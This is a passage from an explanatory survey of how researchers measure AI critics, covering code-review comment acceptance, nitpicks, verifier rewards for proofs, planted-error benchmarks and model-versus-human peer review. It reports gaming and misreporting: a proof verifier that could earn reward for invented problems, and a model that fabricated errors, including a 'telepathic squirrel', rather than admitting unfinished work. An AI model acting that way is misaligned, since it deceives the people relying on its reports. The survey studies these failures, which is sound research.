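Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being correct and, if correct, would save 60 minutes of later work. It takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Its expected value is 42 − 5 − 3 = 34 minutes. A comment about a typo may be sure to be correct, but if it saves 1 minute and takes 2 to check, its value is −1 minute. OpenAI gives a typo in someone's personal research notebook as an example of a flaw that may not be worth commenting on.

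When GPT-5 reviewed code by looking only at the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

Several studies have measured how often people act on comments from automated reviewers. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, compared older tools on GitHub with human reviewers on the same projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined the replies developers wrote to CodeRabbit, a popular tool, between 2023 and 2025. Cynthia and colleagues counted how many comments from three coding agents were in threads that someone had marked as resolved.

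| Reviewer | Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older tools | Sun and colleagues | Comments addressed in later code changes | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Human reviewers on the same projects | Sun and colleagues | Comments addressed in later code changes | 60.0% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, used inside OpenAI | Trębacz and colleagues | Comments followed by a code change from the author | 52.7% |
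| CodeRabbit | Lin and colleagues | Accepted comments, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
| Copilot | Cynthia and colleagues | Threads marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Cynthia and colleagues | Threads marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | Cynthia and colleagues | Threads marked as resolved | 54.8% |

We can't use the table to rank the tools, because the studies counted different things on different projects. The figures for the older tools are low partly because many of their comments gave developers nothing specific to fix. For the most widely used tool, 40.4% of comments contained no issue or only general advice, such as to "test thoroughly." Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers addressed about 25% of those from the best tool and 75% of those from people.

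### Comments that developers call wrong

Lin and colleagues found that developers rejected 56.3% of the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments they replied to. The researchers sorted the rejections by reason:

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| It reported a problem that didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
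| It was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

False alarms therefore made up about 24% of all comments with replies. In one example, CodeRabbit flagged a "critical" bug that would make a program load new pages forever. The developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop couldn't happen.

None of these categories quite matches nitpicks. A comment can be important even if the developer prefers another style, and a developer may reject a serious complaint because the code is only a prototype. CodeRabbit labeled some of its comments as nitpicks. In one, it suggested shortening a set of repetitive tests, and the developer replied that the existing code was readable enough.

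The rejection rate may be too high because of how the researchers sorted the replies. GPT-5.1 did most of the sorting and was instructed to label a reply as a rejection unless it accepted the comment or called in another person. A developer who asked CodeRabbit a question would count as rejecting its comment. The model's labels agreed substantially with human labels on a sample of 297 comments.

Not every comment about style or structure is a nitpick. Classic studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that roughly 75% of human review comments concern maintainability, such as readability and naming, rather than bugs. By contrast, 75.9% of CodeRabbit's comments concern how the code functions. Developers rejected both types about equally often, but for different reasons. They dismissed 35.8% of comments about functional defects as invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments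 about maintainability.

### Whether an ignored comment is a nitpick

Identifying nitpicks by looking for comments that nobody acted on assumes that developers fix every important problem and ignore every trivial one. Cynthia and colleagues tested part of this assumption by reading 470 discussions of comments still marked as unresolved.

In 114 of these discussions, the developer had fixed the problem or agreed to fix it, but nobody had marked the thread as resolved. In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. Developers dismissed only 11 comments as having little value. An unresolved comment is therefore a poor sign of a nitpick, at least when someone has replied to it.

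The comments without replies could differ from those with replies. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply, and a developer who considers a comment trivial may not answer it. Developers replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments, so its data has the same gap.

Developers also act on many trivial comments because they are easy to fix. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers acted on 83.7% of the comments that gave no explanation, compared with about 71% of all comments. Most of the unexplained comments were about things like documentation, naming and visual layout. Developers also acted on 75.5% of the comments that included a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of those that didn't.

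Even a resolved thread may describe a problem that still exists. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a developer who reformats a line without fixing the bug in it. GitHub may then mark the comment as outdated because the line has changed.

Alenezi built artificial histories of small Python programs containing 441 flaws and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. When a flaw was still present, the rule marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. Because the histories were artificial, the result doesn't show how often this mistake happens on GitHub.

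When a developer fixes a typo, reviewers might have approved the change even with the typo still there. Showing that a comment was a nitpick would therefore take an experiment that repairs the flaw and tests whether the reviewers' judgment changes.

### Checking a critique with a second model

A second model can check a critique before anyone sees it or before developers use it in training. DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. A model called the verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal error. At first, DeepSeek rewarded the verifier for matching the score given by human experts:

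Score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This reward ignores the list of problems. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could also give it 0, invent every problem on its list and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses, and its own ratings are also 0, 0.5 or 1. The new reward multiplies the two:

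Total reward = score reward × meta-verifier's rating

A third factor makes the reward zero if the analysis has the wrong format. The table shows the reward the verifier would get for different analyses of a proof with a fatal error, assuming the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
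| Gives 0 and names the fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and names the fatal error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0 and names only invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1 and finds no errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward still needs the experts' score. The meta-verifier checks only the problems that an analysis lists. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The score reward, however, penalizes the verifier for overlooking a fatal error.

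With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. This suggests that the verifier invented fewer problems. But it was trained to earn high ratings from the same meta-verifier that measured the quality, so some of the increase could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

DeepSeek later used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs. The verifier analyzed each proof many times. When an analysis reported a problem, it counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

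Some systems also use a second model to check automated code reviews. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best method for filtering false warnings from conventional bug-finding software was 93% to 94% accurate on a company's code. Such a filter can remove false warnings but can't find bugs the software missed. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a similar check, used at the software company Atlassian, for whether the claims in a model's review comments fit the surrounding code. A comment about a misspelled variable name could pass this check because the misspelling is there, even if nobody cares about it.

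For code, a test can sometimes replace the second model's judgment. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the critic's corrected version through the same tests. If the original already passes, the critic has probably invented the flaw, although the tests may not cover the case the critique is about.

It is harder for a second model to judge whether a true complaint is important. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does this to a limited extent, by lowering its rating when a minor error doesn't justify a score of 0. But if a proof has two fatal errors, the verifier can earn the full reward by naming either one. The scoring rules also define what counts as fatal, whereas people comparing two letters or stories have no shared rules for this.

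Comparing critiques with people's reasons helps weak checkers most. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 49 critiques. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 13 when it judged the critiques directly, and on 36 when it compared the critiques' core arguments with those in the human comments.

In the refund email example, a second model given the shop's rules could reject the claim that they forbid refunds on kettles. It would find that the complaints about the deadline, the tone and the spelling are all true. To identify the tone as the reason for the refusal, it would need the supervisor's responses to corrected versions of the email.

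## Serious errors that critics miss

A second model can filter out false complaints, but it can't restore a flaw that the critic left out. A critic may never notice a serious error, such as the wrong deadline in the refund email. It may also recognize that something is wrong without saying what, for example by giving the email a low score because of the deadline but complaining only about the spelling. Or it may list the deadline ninth, after eight remarks about commas, with no sign that it matters more.

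A critic that overlooks errors needs to be more capable or have more time to look for them. If it recognizes the errors but leaves them out of its critique, changing the question it is asked may be enough.

### Errors the critic doesn't notice

Researchers usually measure detection by planting errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, did this with 2025 papers from a major machine learning conference. They built their benchmark in five steps:

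1. A model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, reads a paper and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines the claim.
3. A fresh copy of the same model removes errors that are invalid or look too easy.
4. Another fresh copy searches the altered paper, knowing that it contains an error. If it finds the error, the researchers discard that error.
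5. The researchers turn each altered paper into a PDF and keep one error per paper from each model.

Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 passed the filtering. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers.

Five models then read the PDFs and returned up to ten excerpts that they believed contained errors, with the most significant first. An excerpt counted as correct if a judging model matched it to the planted error, or if its wording was close enough to an affected passage:

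Similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other / number of words in the longer passage)

The threshold was 0.5. The researchers also compared parts of each excerpt and affected passage, because the two could differ in length. They checked the scoring on 253 cases in which two human annotators agreed, and it matched their answer in 246.

| Model | Error in first excerpt | Error in first three | Error in first ten | Median number of excerpts |
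|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

These rates are low partly by design, because the benchmark includes only errors missed by the model that inserted them. But the scoring is lenient. It checks only whether a model picked the right passage, so a model could get credit for flagging that passage for the wrong reason.

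Newer models do better on other benchmarks. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model review a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. The test used 24 papers from eight fields with errors planted in them, and a comment got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained the planted error. With GPT-5.5, the program caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper from a single prompt. The program caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

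For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 in June 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52. All the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Checking a sentence against the rest of the paper can reveal that it is false, but finding an omission requires knowledge of what the paper should contain.

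The rise from 39% to 71% doesn't measure progress, because the errors in the newer benchmarks didn't have to be ones that a strong model had missed, and the critics could make many more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, while the models in the FLAWS test could return at most ten excerpts.

Critics also miss more errors when they check many documents at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* by Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when it checked documents one at a time, but 2.8% in large batches. It invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that wasn't in any of the documents, instead of reporting that it hadn't finished the job.

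*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on experiment designs from published machine learning papers, each paired with a copy that had one flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and chose the sounder design each time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When models rated each design separately, which is closer to what a critic normally does, Opus 5 gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

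A critic may also miss an error because nobody asked it to look for one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) deliberately broke the reasoning in research papers and, according to Xi and colleagues, asked models for ordinary reviews. They then measured whether breaking the reasoning changed how much the reviews focused on soundness. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers." But this test doesn't show whether a model overlooked the broken logic or noticed it and wrote about something else. In an earlier study that Xi and colleagues cite, GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper and did better when asked to find errors.

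### Problems the critic recognizes but doesn't state

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this failure in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarize what a passage says about a particular topic and to critique such summaries. They wanted to know whether the critiques would help people find flaws, and whether they included every flaw the models could detect.

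Raters wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from a model, which they could copy and edit. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw in the summary. Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

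The researchers checked whether raters who saw many suggestions were accepting bad ones by asking the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the critiques. These writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when raters worked alone, so the extra critiques weren't noticeably worse. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The paper describes raters with help as finding the flaw 50% more often, although the percentages amount to an increase of about two-thirds.

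For the second question, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: writing answers (generation), telling good answers from bad ones (discrimination), and explaining what is wrong with an answer (critique). They put all three on one scale by using each to choose between answers:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **D** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and picks the one it considers less likely to have a flaw. Its estimate for each answer is *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)), where the probabilities are those it gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the answer can be criticized.
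- **C** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person's ratings of the critiques decide between them. The answer whose critique is less severe wins, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe.

The important comparison is between discrimination and critique:

CD gap = *D* − *C*

Suppose answers are rated from 1 to 7, and a single answer averages 5.0. If the model's own estimates pick answers that average 5.6 and its critiques pick answers that average 5.3, the CD gap is the difference, 0.3. Both methods choose between answers from the same model, which the researchers trained on all the tasks together. So if the model's estimates rate an answer as worse but its critique doesn't lead a person to the same conclusion, the model seems to have information that is missing from the critique.

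The gap was positive for summaries and showed no sign of shrinking with larger models. It was also positive for a logic task in which the model had to satisfy a list of conditions and a critique named one that the answer did not meet. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detected a flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a particular rater's writing style and associate it with poor summaries, which would make its estimate useful even if it had detected no flaw in the summary. Part of the gap also comes from asking for only one critique. When people rated eight critiques of each answer, the answers selected using those critiques were better, which suggests that the model could describe some of the flaws its first critique missed.

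The measure is also biased in the other direction. The model's critiques can include guesses because a person checks whether each flaw is real, but its own estimate is made without that help. The gap can therefore be negative even when the critiques leave out some of the model's knowledge.

A simpler test compares how often a critic rejects flawed work with how often it names the right flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides expert-annotated solutions for such a test, some flawed and some correct. Suppose a critic rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the right error in only 50. It has rejected at least 30 without giving the right reason. It may have detected errors it didn't describe, or it may be guessing. Testing it on correct solutions helps distinguish these cases, because a critic that rejects everything will reject those too.

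The experiment-design test gave little evidence that models recognize flaws they don't name. For pairs where a model chose correctly in only one of the two presentation orders, Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 check whether the explanation for the correct choice named the planted flaw. More than 86% of these explanations did for the more capable models, as did 75.7% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the models had the advantage of being able to see what had changed between two nearly identical texts.

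By contrast, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, November 2026) found a large gap between what models judge and what they write. Zyskind asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Most of its other answers acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier work had already covered most of it. All six leading systems had gaps of at least 30 percentage points, and across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

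On originality, the models' ordinary answers were harsher than the judgments they gave separately. A model that reviews papers this way could criticize a paper as unoriginal while judging its question to be new. Asking the models to state their judgment first helped only a little, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind did much better by asking separately for the model's judgment and its checks of the cited papers, then assembling the answer from them. This brought out information that the ordinary question had missed and raised Astra's rate of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

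### Serious errors buried among minor ones

When a critique lists the decisive flaw somewhere in the middle of 51 comments, readers can't tell from the list how much that flaw matters, but most benchmarks would still count it as caught.

The FLAWS results give some idea of how well models rank errors. When GPT-5 found the planted error, it ranked that error first only 23% of the time (9.0 / 39.1). It typically returned eight or nine excerpts, so a random order would have put the error first about 12% of the time. For DeepSeek's model, the figure was 17%, against about 13% for a random order. The planted error invalidated one of the paper's main claims, so it should usually have ranked near the top, though some papers may have had a more serious error of their own.

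*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of model-written paper reviews, seems to show the opposite. It measures whether a review puts critical flaws ahead of minor ones, and every system scored about 0.97, as did human reviewers. Both results can be right, because putting a flaw in the method ahead of a typo is easier than working out which of nine technical complaints invalidates the paper's main claim.

Models reviewing code seem to catch serious defects at least as often as trivial ones. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 found 66% of critical defects and 58% of trivial ones, and detection rates for most of the other models fell more clearly as defects became less severe. In the examples the researchers inspected, trivial defects often depended on subtle conventions, while severe ones had more obvious effects on the program's behavior.

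A benchmark can also give more credit for finding serious errors. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores code reviews with a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one, a high-severity finding twice as much and a low-severity finding half as much. Suppose a program has one critical flaw and four low-severity ones. One critic reports only the critical flaw, and another reports only the four low-severity ones. Under ordinary F1, the critic that found the critical flaw scores 0.33 and the other scores 0.89. With the weights, their scores are 0.80 and 0.50. But a critic that reported all five flaws would get full marks whatever order it listed them in, so the weights don't penalize it for putting the critical flaw last.

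Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out why they chose flawed designs. Often the model had identified the relevant problem but treated it as unimportant. In one case, a model noticed that the flawed design's captions "introduce a minor supervision leak," meaning they gave the method information it shouldn't have had. The model still preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Other models excused a flaw because the practice was common in the field, or listed problems in both designs without working out which one mattered most.

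The models' judgment improved when the researchers gave them separate reviews of the two designs, with the problems sorted by severity. The reviews didn't reveal that anyone had planted a flaw, so some of the original mistakes probably came from weighing problems poorly. Telling the models that one design was flawed also helped, and adding the type of flaw helped more. Those hints make an error easier both to find and to weigh, so we can't tell from them whether the models had missed the flaw or weighed it poorly.

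Some evidence also links the severity of a critic's comments to what people think of a paper. Nguyen and colleagues paired well-received papers with poorly received ones, based on citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores, and checked which paper in each pair got more comments from OpenAIReview. With GPT-5.5, the poorly received paper had more "major" comments 78% of the time and more "moderate" ones 91% of the time, counting ties as half. The number of minor comments was only weakly related to a paper's reception. People may have disliked the poorly received papers for reasons other than the problems the critic found.

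### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A critic's score on planted errors predicts its performance on real work only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Models write many of the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may be easy for other models to spot, which would make critics' scores too high. FLAWS keeps only errors that a strong model missed, which would lower scores instead. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted to test CriticGPT were also harder to find than natural ones.

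An inserted error may also leave clues. A number changed in one paragraph may contradict a table ten pages later, whereas a researcher who made a mistake at the start would probably have carried it through the whole paper. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model alter several passages for a single error.

Some planted errors aren't real errors, so a model that fails to identify one hasn't necessarily missed a flaw. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 false and 5 ambiguous. This matters most for the hardest cases. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review a sample of their pairs. The reviewers confirmed the flaw in about 93% of the pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had failed. In most of the rejected cases, the reviewers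 agreed that the design had changed but didn't think it was clearly worse.

The proportions of different error types may be unrealistic even if each planted error is realistic. Litvak chose errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in published psychology papers. He suggests estimating this from the critics' results. If a critic catches 10% of planted errors of a certain type and finds 5 such errors in a sample of real papers, the sample probably contains about 50. The method requires someone to confirm that the 5 are real, and it fails for omissions that no system catches, because the estimate would require dividing by zero.

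Researchers can also use errors that occurred naturally. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes known defects from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, and measures the share of cases in which at least one review comment identifies the defect. This avoids invented mistakes, but the code may contain other defects that nobody has labeled. Real errors in papers are harder to use because, as Xi and colleagues note, researchers who withdraw a paper often don't specify what was wrong.

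### Errors that people miss too

Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers also missed major errors and recommended accepting the papers. If a reviewer would have reached the same verdict on a corrected version, the error wasn't decisive, and leaving it out doesn't make a critique less faithful to that verdict. It does make the critique less helpful, since the reviewer would have benefited from knowing about the error.

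This makes a high detection rate ambiguous. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters working alone found the hidden flaw in only 27% of the misleading summaries. A critic that opened every critique with the hidden flaw would have been very useful to them. But in most cases the raters had missed that flaw, so the critique would have been a poor guide to why they rated a summary low.

An error that nobody notices can still change a verdict. Suppose a paper reports that a treatment works twice as well as it does. A reviewer believes the figure and recommends acceptance, but she would have rejected the paper if it had given the correct one. A critic that misses this error can't explain why she recommended acceptance.

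Detection rates don't measure whether a missed error would have changed reviewers' recommendations. Xi and colleagues had annotators check whether the planted errors were valid and whether the models had found them. Because planted-error benchmarks include both the original and the altered version of each paper, researchers could also give the originals to some reviewers and the altered versions to others, then compare their recommendations. If an error changed the recommendations, missing it would count against a critic's faithfulness.

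## Model and human critics on the same work

Peer review lets researchers test whether a critic can find flaws that nobody planted, in addition to errors chosen in advance. Reviewers write down their objections to a paper, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and some conferences publish both the reviews and the recommendation. Researchers can have a model review the same paper and compare its objections with the human ones.

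How much model and human critiques seem to agree depends on how a study compares them. Two reviewers who complain about weak experiments have raised the same topic, but one may want more datasets and the other a fairer comparison with earlier methods. A study that counts topics would treat these reviews as agreeing, while one that matches individual flaws wouldn't. The largest studies count topics or types of comment.

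### What people and models complain about

In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model, review 11,560 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They then split the model's reviews and 46,748 human reviews into separate points and sorted the points by type.

On the average paper, 45% of the human complaints and 38% of Gemma's were "higher-order," meaning they concerned the paper's ideas, contribution or significance rather than its facts or procedures. Gemma more often explained why something was a problem. Its questions more often required the authors to connect several parts of the paper, while people's questions more often pointed to a specific improvement. These gaps were similar for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

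On 600 of the papers, the researchers also tried a prompt that told Gemma to focus on what experts care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. The prompt mostly produced longer arguments about the same kinds of flaw. Gemma's share of higher-order complaints rose only from 38% to 41%, but its score for how fully it argued its complaints rose from 1.77 to 2.96 on a five-point scale. People scored 1.58.

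Gemma also did the sorting, and it agreed with a human check 78% of the time on whether a complaint was higher-order. Most of the differences remained when the researchers used another model, Qwen3-32B, to write or sort the reviews. But these are averages over thousands of papers, so two critics could have identical profiles without ever naming the same flaw in the same paper.

Stronger models also differ from people in emphasis. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A clustering program grouped the complaints into 14 themes, such as unclear writing, limited novelty and missing statistical analysis. Several major themes were common to both sets of reviews, but complaints about missing comparisons with earlier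 methods were more frequent in the model reviews, and complaints about the amount of computation required were more frequent in the human ones.

Models often ask for more comparisons, perhaps because that request suits almost any machine learning paper. The clusters can't show whether the request was good for a particular paper, or whether a human reviewer of that paper also made it.

### Matching individual flaws

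*PRISM*, the benchmark of model-written reviews, describes two papers in enough detail to compare the individual flaws that people and models found. The first paper proposes a way to train models to work on unfamiliar kinds of data. Three human reviewers together found 11 valid flaws in it, and Reviewer2, an automated review system, also found 11. Only two flaws appeared on both lists, so the lists contained 20 different flaws in total.

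Reviewer2 examined the mathematics more closely than the human reviewers did. It identified, for example, a formula that treats the gradients of different parameters as independent, although they are often correlated in practice. The human reviewers were better at noticing claims that went beyond the evidence. One noted that the paper claims its method helps models learn features that hold across different kinds of data but never measures this directly. Reviewer2 also reported some flaws that didn't exist, such as an inadequate explanation of computing costs, although the paper reports training times.

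None of this shows what drove the conference's decision. All 20 flaws were minor, and the paper was accepted for an oral presentation, which few papers receive. If the conference had rejected it, the two shared flaws might have influenced the decision more than the other 18, or they might have had no influence.

The second paper is about using language models to set up optimization problems. Four people together found 14 valid flaws, and Reviewer2 also found 14. Half of the flaws the people found concerned the experiments, such as the lack of a comparison with conventional solvers. Reviewer2 focused more on the method's limits, such as whether it would work on problems with thousands of variables. These counts don't show how many flaws the two lists had in common.

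PRISM's overall scores don't measure agreement either. The benchmark pools the valid flaws found by people and models into one list and scores each reviewer on the share they found. In the first case, the people and Reviewer2 would each score 11/20, or 55%, even though they agreed on only two flaws. Across 600 papers, Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws on these lists, compared with 31% for human reviewers. A system that finds many valid flaws adds them to the list, which raises its own score and lowers everyone else's.

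The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. Its managers record the most important issues from these evaluations and label each one as necessary to address, optional but important, or unsure. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these issues with the ones that a model raised.

Their supplement, *Results*, defines coverage as the share of the experts' issues that the model also raised, counting only matches with a quality of at least 30%. A stricter version, weighted coverage, averages match quality across all the experts' issues. If the experts raised four issues and the model's best matches were 90%, 40%, 30% and 0%, coverage would be 75% but weighted coverage only 40%, because two of the three counted matches were loose.

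Coverage varied widely. On some papers the model raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns, and on others it missed important ones. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the issues in this comparison and also judged the matches, so it may have counted too many. An unmatched issue could still be valid, since an individual expert may have raised it without the manager adding it to the list.

Agreement on ratings was easier to interpret because the study had a human baseline. Two experts' overall ratings of the same papers had a rank correlation of 0.43, and the adjusted correlation between GPT-5 Pro's ratings and an expert's was 0.44. The human comparison covered only 37 papers, so the true human figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. Still, the model's ratings seem to agree with an expert's about as well as another expert's do, even though its critiques sometimes miss the experts' main concerns.

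### Whether critiques change with the paper's quality

If a critic's complaints track what leads people to reject papers, those complaints should differ between good and bad papers. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, tested this on 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. They chose papers whose reviewers had largely agreed, then grouped the papers by score as good, borderline or weak. Five models, including GPT-4o, reviewed the papers, and a program counted the scientific concepts, such as methods, tasks and metrics, in each review.

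| ICLR 2025 papers | Concepts in human "weaknesses" sections | Concepts in GPT-4o's "weaknesses" sections | GPT-4o's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.12 | 3.70 | 59% |
| Borderline | 11.20 | 3.87 | 65% |
| Weak | 13.68 | 3.91 | 71% |

Human reviewers mentioned 50% more concepts under "weaknesses" for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o mentioned less than 6% more. They also mentioned fewer concepts under "strengths" as papers got worse, while GPT-4o mentioned about seven regardless of quality. GPT-4o's reviews therefore gave little sign of which papers the human reviewers had liked.

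Counting concepts is a crude way to measure criticism, because a fatal objection may involve only one concept. The comparison also favors people, because papers were classed as "weak" in this study based on their reviewers' low scores, and the same reviewers wrote the human criticisms. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has a reason to explain the decision at length.

In a less extreme sample of 804 human reviews, *PRAIB* (2026) counted separate points and found only slightly more weaknesses for rejected papers (5.93 on average) than for accepted ones (5.24). Li, Xiao and colleagues found a larger difference partly because they compared the top and bottom 2.5% of papers. Most decisions are closer, and for those the content of the complaints probably matters more than their number.

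PRISM concludes that only human reviews predict whether a paper is accepted. Human reviewers found a share of the known critical flaws that was 4.9 percentage points higher in rejected papers than in accepted ones. None of the five automated systems showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

The conclusion is too strong. Reviewer2's difference was 5.8 points in the same direction, larger than the human difference, but it wasn't significant because Reviewer2's scores varied about twice as much from paper to paper. Human reviews also have an unfair advantage in predicting the decision, because the people who make the decision read them.

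Newer models rate accepted papers higher than rejected ones. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as people did. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. None of the three models' ratings distinguished oral presentations from posters, but human ratings did, with a median of 6.5 for oral presentations and 5.33 for posters.

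A model can give a rejected paper a low rating for a reason no reviewer had, just as it can choose the right chatbot answer for the wrong reason. The researchers pooled accepted and rejected papers when they analyzed the themes, so their results don't show whether the models' complaints were also related to the acceptance decisions.

### Which objections reach the decision

A conference doesn't act on every complaint in a review. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) traced objections from the reviews of 101 papers to the notes in which area chairs explained their decisions. Each area chair had read only the reviews from one committee.

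| Reviewers who raised the objection | Number of objections | Share that reached the note |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

Whether an objection was true had little effect on whether it reached the area chair's note. The researchers checked objections against the papers, and among those raised by a single reviewer, about 5% of both the upheld and the refuted objections appeared in the note. A critic that made only valid objections could therefore still poorly predict what the area chair would write.

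A critique is more likely to match the area chair's note if it names an objection shared by three reviewers than if it names one raised by a single reviewer. But single-reviewer objections were so common that they still made up about half of the objections that reached the notes, and a reference list limited to points of agreement would omit them. Even with loose matching, only 54.6% of the claims in the notes appeared in the committee's reviews, so comparing a model's critique with the reviews alone would miss many of the area chairs' stated reasons.

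The notes are also stated reasons, which may differ from what decided the case. Several reviewers may raise the same flaw because it is easy to see, not because it is serious. One experiment also can't show that every committee, human or automated, works this way.

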